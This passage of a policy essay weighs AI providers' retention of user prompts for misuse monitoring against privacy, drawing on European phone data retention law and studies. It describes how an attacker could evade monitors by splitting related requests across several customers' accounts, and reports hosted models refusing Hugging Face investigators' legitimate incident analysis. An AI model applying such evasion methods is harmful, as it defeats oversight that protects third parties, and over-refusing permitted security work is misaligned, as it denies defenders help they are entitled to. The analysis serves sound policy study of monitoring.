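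These figures are invented, but they show why repeated alerts are more informative than single ones and why a provider would still sometimes need to see the content. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI's preview didn't explain how the system would handle false positives, beyond letting customers share information to appeal.

OpenAI is better placed to deal with a dishonest customer because it decides on enforcement itself. It can also move a customer to Safety Retention and have staff read what its classifiers flag, but it has to give written notice first, and a dishonest customer could then stop or leave. The June rule suited this case better because Anthropic's reviewers could read flagged conversations without relying on the customer. With EFS, much of the protection has to come from vetting organisations before they get access.

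**One actor spread over several customers** may be the hardest of the four to detect. The hacktivist who attacked European parties and media switched between stolen API keys. If such a person splits 12 related requests equally among four companies, each company's records contain three. A monitor that reviews an account after six related requests would review none of the four accounts, although the total is twice the threshold.

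A monitor that groups requests by content, like the one Brown and colleagues tested, could connect them only by comparing records from all four companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention misuse coordinated across accounts, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether their new systems compare different customers or only accounts within the same organisation. If the records are in separate clouds under separate keys, and Amazon and Google run their own safeguards, a comparison of all Claude traffic seems unlikely.

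Anthropic could still compare the alerts it receives. Four similar alerts from four companies in one afternoon would be suspicious, but each company's share of the attack would have to be suspicious enough on its own to trigger an alert. The companies could also let the monitor share a compressed description of each request, though some information about the request's content would then leave the customer's control.

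The new designs therefore seem to preserve monitoring over time better than monitoring across customers. Weaker monitoring across customers is a significant loss, because the best experimental evidence for cross-session monitoring comes from attacks split among accounts.

### What the episode shows about marginal value

In August, Anthropic called 30-day retention essential. In September, it suspended retention for eligible customers, and the replacement entered public beta almost 12 weeks later. Until those customers could use the replacement, misuse monitoring for them was limited to checks on single requests and any classifier results that their zero data retention (ZDR) agreements let Anthropic keep.

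Anthropic seems to have considered this an acceptable risk, at least for customers it trusted. That counts against the strongest claim for the rule, that such models are too dangerous to offer without a month of records. It doesn't show that long-term monitoring is worthless, because Anthropic could expect the exemption to be temporary and the selected customers to be safer than average.

A company's willingness to give up a safeguard is a poor measure of how much harm the safeguard prevents. Anthropic loses the revenue when a bank refuses to buy, but if an attacker uses the bank's account to break into a hospital, much of the damage falls on the hospital. Suppose the rule would cost Anthropic $50 million in lost sales and prevent $80 million of damage, of which Anthropic would have borne only $5 million. Anthropic would gain $45 million by dropping the rule, even though the rule would prevent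 more damage than it cost in sales. These numbers are invented, and the rule could just as well have prevented very little damage.

The companies have published no figures on the misuse they detected using 30 days of records. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argues for 30 days in particular. OpenAI also keeps ordinary API logs for up to 30 days, so the number may be based on convention as much as evidence.

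When Anthropic released EFS, it cited an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Like the GTG-1002 case, this example supports comparing sessions more strongly than it supports keeping records for 30 days.

Even a total for all Claude users would exaggerate the rule's benefit, since Anthropic already kept most users' prompts. The relevant figure is the number of misuse cases that Anthropic found at organisations that previously had ZDR, and found only because of the stored records. There may have been few such cases, since the rule had been in force for only 84 days when Anthropic announced the change. Anthropic could still have published the number, along with how many days separated the first and last requests in each case.

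The rule also affected how many organisations had a powerful model that someone could misuse. An organisation that refused retention could keep using older Claude models, so anyone who stole its key got a weaker model. The September exemption gave some of those organisations access to Fable 5 without the extra monitoring, which made their keys more valuable to a thief.

On the other hand, a strict retention rule could push honest companies towards open-weight models on their own servers, where no AI provider would warn them about a thief or a rogue employee. Even if EFS and Private Safety Processing detect less than Anthropic's original rule would have, they could prevent some harm by keeping those companies on hosted models.

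## How much loss of privacy the marginal value can justify

Storing everyone's prompts for thirty days harms honest people in several ways, and storing them for only seven would reduce some of these harms much more than others. Only the harms that grow with time count against the extra weeks, since any harm that is just as large at seven days is a reason not to store prompts at all.

### What stored prompts can cost people

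A provider's employee may read a stored prompt, a thief may steal it, or a court may order the provider to hand it over. The amount of data at risk grows with the number of people covered and the length of the window. If 1,000 people at a law firm each have ten conversations a day, a breach exposes 70,000 conversations under a seven-day window and 300,000 under a 30-day one. The longer window reveals more about each person but exposes few additional people, because most regular users will have used the service within the past week.

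A week of prompts may show that a lawyer is working on a merger, while a month may show how the whole negotiation went. Reading prompts together reveals more about an innocent person's work than reading them separately, just as it does for slow-building misuse.

How much a legal demand can expose depends directly on the length of the retention window, since a court can obtain only what still exists. If a demand arrives two months after a conversation, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days will usually have nothing to hand over unless it has flagged the conversation. How much staff read depends more on the number of flags, though a longer window lets reviewers read further back in each case.

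Self-censorship is harder to see. Someone may decide not to ask about an illness, a dispute with an employer or a flaw in their company's software because a stranger might read the question. This harm grows with the number of people monitored, but probably not much with the length of the monitoring window, since someone who fears being read has reason to keep quiet whether the window is short or long. It is also hard to separate from deterrence, because an announcement that scares off a fraudster also reaches the staff of every honest customer, and the provider can't control who takes it seriously.

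Wrongful flags increase with the number of people monitored. If the monitor counts suspicious requests, they also increase with the length of the monitoring window. For example, the security researcher's requests every two weeks would trigger a review only under a 90-day window. A flagged user may lose access in the middle of a job or have to explain private work to a manager.

But a longer history can also clear people. *Ermittlungstaktische und beweisrechtliche Bedeutung von Verkehrsdaten* (Berger, 2015), by a judge at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, gives an example from phone records. Prosecutors accused a man of robbing a pizza courier because the phone used to place the order seemed to be his. On the last day of the trial, the court checked where the phone had been three days before the robbery. The phone had been in northern Schleswig-Holstein, while witnesses placed the man in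 Hamburg. Someone else might have been using it, so the court acquitted him.

Finally, people may want to use the records for purposes other than safety. A provider could train new models on them, and an employer could check how its staff spend their time. Longer records are more useful for these purposes, so the risk grows with the window as well as with the number of people. Moving the records into the customer's own cloud account gives the provider fewer opportunities to misuse them but may give the employer more. For example, a bank may trust its own storage more than Anthropic's, but its clerks may worry more about the bank than about a reviewer at an AI company.

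### Proportionality

European courts use a test called proportionality to decide whether a measure may limit a right. It has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must serve a purpose that could justify limiting the right.
2. **Suitability.** It must help to achieve that purpose.
3. **Necessity.** No less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. **Balance.** The benefit must be large enough to justify what people lose.

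Preventing break-ins and biological attacks is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute over long retention periods concerns the other three steps. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also applies necessity to time, because its storage-limitation rule lets an organisation keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. The rule doesn't set a number of days, so a company that keeps prompts for thirty days needs a reason why ten would not be enough.

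The best-known judgment on storing everyone's communications records is *Digital Rights Ireland*, which the EU's Court of Justice delivered in April 2014. It concerned a 2006 directive that required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023, *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies*). In a passage that Berger quotes, the Court accepted that these records were useful for investigating serious crime. But it declared the directive invalid because, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the directive seriously interfered with private life without limiting that interference to what was strictly necessary.

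The judgment is only an analogy for an AI company's own rule. Just Security (2014) explains that the directive required companies to collect and retain data, so a phone customer who objected could not switch to a company that kept nothing. Anthropic's rule is a condition for using certain products. A customer who dislikes it can use an older Claude model, another provider or an open-weight model, although an employee whose firm accepts the rule may have no say. Thirty days is also much shorter than six months. But prompts contain the substance of people's work, which is usually more sensitive than a list of calls.

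Open-weight models affect the suitability of long-term monitoring less than critics suggest. A measure can be suitable even if it works only some of the time, and capable actors such as GTG-1002 did use hosted models. A long monitoring window would be unsuitable if it achieved nothing, or if it drove so many actors to unmonitored models that harm increased. No one has yet measured whether extending the window beyond the first week helps at all.

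Open-weight models matter most when weighing the benefit of monitoring against the loss of privacy, because any harm that an actor would have done anyway with a privately run model must be subtracted from the benefit. They also slightly reduce the loss of privacy, since people who object strongly to having their data stored can use them instead. How much this option helps those people depends on whether they can afford the hardware and manage with a weaker model.

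### What happened when Germany stopped keeping phone records

Germany began requiring phone and internet companies to retain traffic data in 2008, and its Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law on 2 March 2010. Researchers could therefore look for changes both when companies started keeping everyone's records and when they stopped. *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues, 2011) examined whether the end of retention had left gaps in public protection. The Federal Office of Justice commissioned the study from the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law.

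The researchers mainly measured clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. They followed these rates for different offences from 1987 to 2010 and compared Germany with Austria and with Switzerland, which had retained such data for about ten years. They also interviewed police officers, prosecutors and judges, and looked into murder cases that the federal police had cited as examples of the problem.

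An English version of the conclusions (Max Planck Institute, 2022) reports no change in clearance rates that data retention, or ending it, could explain, even for computer crime. Switzerland's clearance rates in 2009 were not systematically higher. Most of the killings on the police list had been solved and tried with no sign that investigators had needed retained data.

Many investigators disagreed. Albrecht (2012), who led the study, reports in *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* that officers in every field considered access to past records indispensable. Some also described a form of displacement. They thought offenders who understood the technology could exploit differences in how long phone companies kept data.

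Albrecht acknowledges that the researchers could not run a direct test because they had no control group, and that they would have noticed only a drastic fall in clearance rates. If police record six million crimes a year and retained data help them solve 10,000 more, the clearance rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points, which other changes could easily hide. For part of the period, a temporary court order also blocked almost all access to retained data for internet offences, so the police could hardly use the records where they might have mattered most.

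Berger criticises the study on similar grounds. He thinks that something else might have kept clearance rates stable, and that the conclusions gave too little weight to what practitioners said. He also points out that phone records often provide only a first lead: police use them to identify a suspect, who then confesses, and the records never appear in the final judgment.

Frank Hofmann, a Social Democratic member of parliament, argued that the study could prove nothing either way. In his party's statement, *Justizministerin bewertet Gutachten durch die ideologische Brille* (2012), he shows that clearance rates can mislead. The rate for internet crime fell from 82.9% in 2007 to 75.7% in 2009 because people reported many more crimes, even though police solved about 8,200 more cases. The magazine *Der Spiegel* suggested that the justice ministry had got the report it wanted. The Institute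 rejected this in *Empirische Studie des Max-Planck-Instituts für ausländisches und internationales Strafrecht* (2012), saying it had disagreed with its client over a contract, not the findings.

### Evidence that retention deters crime

Maennig and Wilhelm measured the amount of crime instead of the share that police solved. Using data from 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019, they compared regions where data retention had begun with regions where it had not yet begun. After two years, property crime was about 8% lower where companies retained data. They found no reliable effect on violent crime. When countries ended retention, property crime rose by about 4% in the same year and was 8% to 9% higher in the years after.

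The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) describes a newer version of the research, which covers eleven countries. Clearance rates rose only slightly, and Maennig attributes most of the fall in crime to a greater fear of being caught.

If he is right, the German study could have missed the main benefit, because retention can deter crimes without changing the clearance rate. If police solve 500 of 1,000 crimes, the rate is 50%. If retention deters 80 of those crimes and police solve 460 of the remaining 920, the rate is still 50%. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it judged its monitoring window only by the number of accounts it banned.

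The evidence for deterrence is fragile, however, and needs confirmation because the result changes direction with the statistical method. Maennig and Wilhelm first used a standard method, which suggested that retention slightly increased crime. They had good reason to distrust it, since it can give the wrong sign when countries adopt a policy at different times and the policy affects them differently. Their explanation for the delayed fall in crime, that offenders learn slowly about new laws, also fits poorly with the rise in crime in the same year that retention ended. They had too little data to study cybercrime, and Maennig warns that the effect may fade as offenders change their tactics.

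Their results do suggest that a provider would have to wait a long time to measure deterrence. Crime fell only after retention had been in place for at least a year, whereas Anthropic's June rule had been in force for 84 days when the company announced the exemption.

Phone users who wanted to avoid data retention also had worse alternatives than AI users have now. In 2011, the digital rights group EDRi argued in *German study finds the data retention ineffective* that people were turning to internet cafés, public telephones and unregistered phone cards, which could also hinder more targeted investigations. Berger doubted that people who download child abuse images would use internet cafés, because they want to do it in private. A model on a home computer offers that privacy. Switching to alternatives is therefore likely to weaken AI monitoring more than it weakened phone data retention,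 and the deterrence found in Europe may be close to the most that AI monitoring could achieve.

### One more campaign in a million conversations

This example extrapolates from the simulated attacks Brown and colleagues used to test their monitors. Given a million harmless conversations and ten attack campaigns, a monitor that judges each conversation alone, with a recall of 55%, would catch 5.5 campaigns on average. One that compares conversations, with a recall of 65.8%, would catch about 6.6, or roughly one more. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, either monitor would also flag 14,700 harmless conversations.

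Both monitors produce those 14,700 flags, so the privacy lost through them doesn't depend on whether the provider compares conversations. The additional loss of privacy comes from keeping material from the million conversations long enough to compare it, which lets the provider catch one more campaign.

The provider could instead use the better monitor to catch 85% of campaigns with about half as many wrongful flags. A rule against storing prompts might therefore not be the less intrusive choice. Similarly, German investigators reported that after retention ended, they sometimes had to intercept the content of phone calls because they no longer had the records that would have helped them narrow down the suspects.

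Real rates could be quite different from those in the example. If each of the ten campaigns involved five conversations, the example would have 20,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the experiment had 100. The advantage of comparing conversations would therefore probably be smaller than in the experiment. The experiment also treated hacking exercises from security competitions as forbidden, although Brown and colleagues don't think a real provider should necessarily refuse them. Allowing them would make real attacks harder to pick out.

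A provider could also reduce wrongful flags with a second check. If that check cleared 99% of the innocent conversations and kept 90% of the campaigns, 147 innocent conversations and about six campaigns would remain for a person to examine. But a person or an automated system would still have read the other 14,500 innocent conversations more closely than usual.

The flags would fall unevenly. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations come from people who do security work, and they receive half the flags. About 37% of their conversations would be flagged, compared with 0.75% of everyone else's. The service would be almost unusable for security workers, even though the average flag rate would be 1.47%.

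Whether catching one more campaign justifies storing the conversations depends mostly on how much damage the campaign would do. If catching it prevents $1 million of damage, the benefit is about $1.08 per stored conversation. If open-weight models would let the attackers do 80% of that damage anyway, the benefit falls to 22 cents. For a $10,000 fraud, with the same 80% assumption, it would be about a fifth of a cent. These amounts are invented, and they include the benefit of comparing conversations over any period, not just a long one.

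### Honest users who leave

Some honest users will choose an open-weight model because a hosted one stores their work or refuses to do it. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's investigators tried to reverse-engineer the attack with hosted models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked these attempts because their safeguards mistook the investigation for an attempted exploit. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

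Refusals caused this problem, so shortening the observation window would not have solved it. A longer record might even have helped, if it had shown that the people asking about the attack worked for the company under attack. That would require a provider to use a customer's history to allow requests as well as to block them. A simpler solution would be to approve security teams before they have an emergency.

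Privacy concerns drive away a different group of users. A law firm that can't let an outside company store its clients' documents may have to use a private model, whatever the provider promises about access. The rented server described earlier would cost about $17,300 a month. If it could serve 200 lawyers, that would be about $87 each, which a large firm could easily afford. A lawyer working alone would have to pay the whole amount or use a much smaller model. Large organisations can therefore afford to avoid monitoring far more easily than small ones.

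Honest users who leave have to work with weaker models, and this can also harm the public. In a July letter opposing a ban on open weights, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The same argument applies to safeguards on hosted models. If those safeguards push defenders towards weaker models while attackers with stolen accounts keep using the strong ones, monitoring loses some of its benefit.

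The number of honest users who have left because of retention is unknown. The Hugging Face case shows that skilled people will switch when a hosted model hinders their work, but it is one incident, and the investigators had a particularly urgent reason to switch.

### Rare disasters and missing attackers

Defenders of long windows can accept that monitoring finds few serious cases and still argue that, if the worst misuse could kill very many people, even a small chance of preventing it might justify a substantial loss of privacy. Suppose a window has a one in 100,000 chance each year of stopping an attack that would kill a million people. It would save an average of ten lives a year. If 95% of the people capable of such an attack would use a private model instead, it would still save an average of one life every two years, which many people would consider a good reason to store some business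 records for a month.

Nobody can tell whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in ten million. An argument that works with any small probability would also justify keeping records for ten years, or letting staff read all of them. A sound argument for the window needs some evidence that the window itself makes the difference. The chikungunya case is some evidence for keeping a project's records once a single-request check has flagged it, but much weaker evidence for keeping everyone else's records.

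A critic can argue that long-term monitoring misses the people who could cause a disaster, because they have the strongest reasons to avoid a monitored model and the most money to spend on a private one. If nearly all of them avoid it, the provider stores the confidential work of thousands of honest organisations to catch fraudsters, many of whom a better check on single requests would stop. The large loss of privacy would then bring only a small reduction in ordinary crime.

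This objection fails where only the newest hosted model can provide the help someone needs, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The possibility of a disaster is a reason to keep records for the few models and subjects where a hosted model can give dangerous help that open-weight models can't yet give, but it is only a weak reason to keep other records.

### Narrower rules

A rule fails the test of necessity if a narrower one would catch nearly as much misuse. The table compares several rules for a provider that handles a million business conversations a day, 20% of them with the most capable models and 1% from flagged accounts. All these figures are invented.

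| What the provider keeps | Conversations it holds | What it is most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 30 million | Projects that take longer than a month |
| Everything for 7 days | 7 million | Related requests more than a week apart |
| The most capable models for 30 days | 6 million | Misuse through weaker models |
| The most capable models for 7 days | 1.4 million | Slow projects and misuse through weaker models |
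| Flagged accounts for 30 days | 300,000 | Everything before the first flag |
| Nothing, because customers hold 30 days | 0, with 30 million held by customers | Dishonest customers and attacks split between customers |

**Covering only the most capable models** fits the idea of marginal value best, because open-weight models can already replace the weaker ones. Anthropic's June rule took this approach. It would miss some misuse, such as the bird flu research on two of Anthropic's weakest models. The larger problem is that Anthropic does not say when it would remove a model from the rule, although the case for storing prompts sent to a hosted model weakens once open-weight models catch up with it. A provider could review the list of covered models every few months and drop any that an open-weight model had matched in the dangerous subjects.

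**Keeping records only for flagged accounts** would protect almost everyone's privacy, but it would lose the early steps of misuse that builds slowly. Albrecht reports that German investigators had the same complaint about "quick freeze", in which a phone company preserves someone's data only after the police ask. They considered it inadequate compared with general retention because it can't recover what the company has already deleted. Records kept after a first warning would still be useful. If a classifier blocked a dangerous biology request, the provider could keep that account's later prompts for months, which would cover most of what Anthropic learned in the chikungunya case.

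**Shortening the retention period** reduces the risks from breaches, legal demands and reuse roughly in proportion to the days removed, but does little to reduce self-censorship. The German data weakly suggest that the most recent records are the most useful, since Albrecht found that police requests mostly concerned fairly short periods. But the investigators he interviewed wanted records kept for six months. They often couldn't begin until a victim reported a crime, whereas an AI provider sees a request as soon as it arrives. A provider therefore needs old records less to start an investigation, though it may need them to find earlier victims.

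Letting customers hold the records keeps the full monitoring window while removing most of the risk that the provider's staff will read them. Someone could still steal them from the customer, or a court could demand them. Employees may also lose privacy if their managers can open the records. The customer should therefore have to restrict access to a few people and log every use, as Anthropic does with its own reviewers.

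A provider could combine these rules by letting vetted customers hold thirty days of records for its most capable models, keeping seven days itself for customers it knows less about, and extending the period only after a flag. In the example above, if vetted customers accounted for half the traffic on the most capable models, the provider would hold 700,000 unflagged conversations instead of 30 million, about 2% as many. To justify keeping the other 98%, it would need to show that they helped it find serious misuse it would have missed with the smaller collection.
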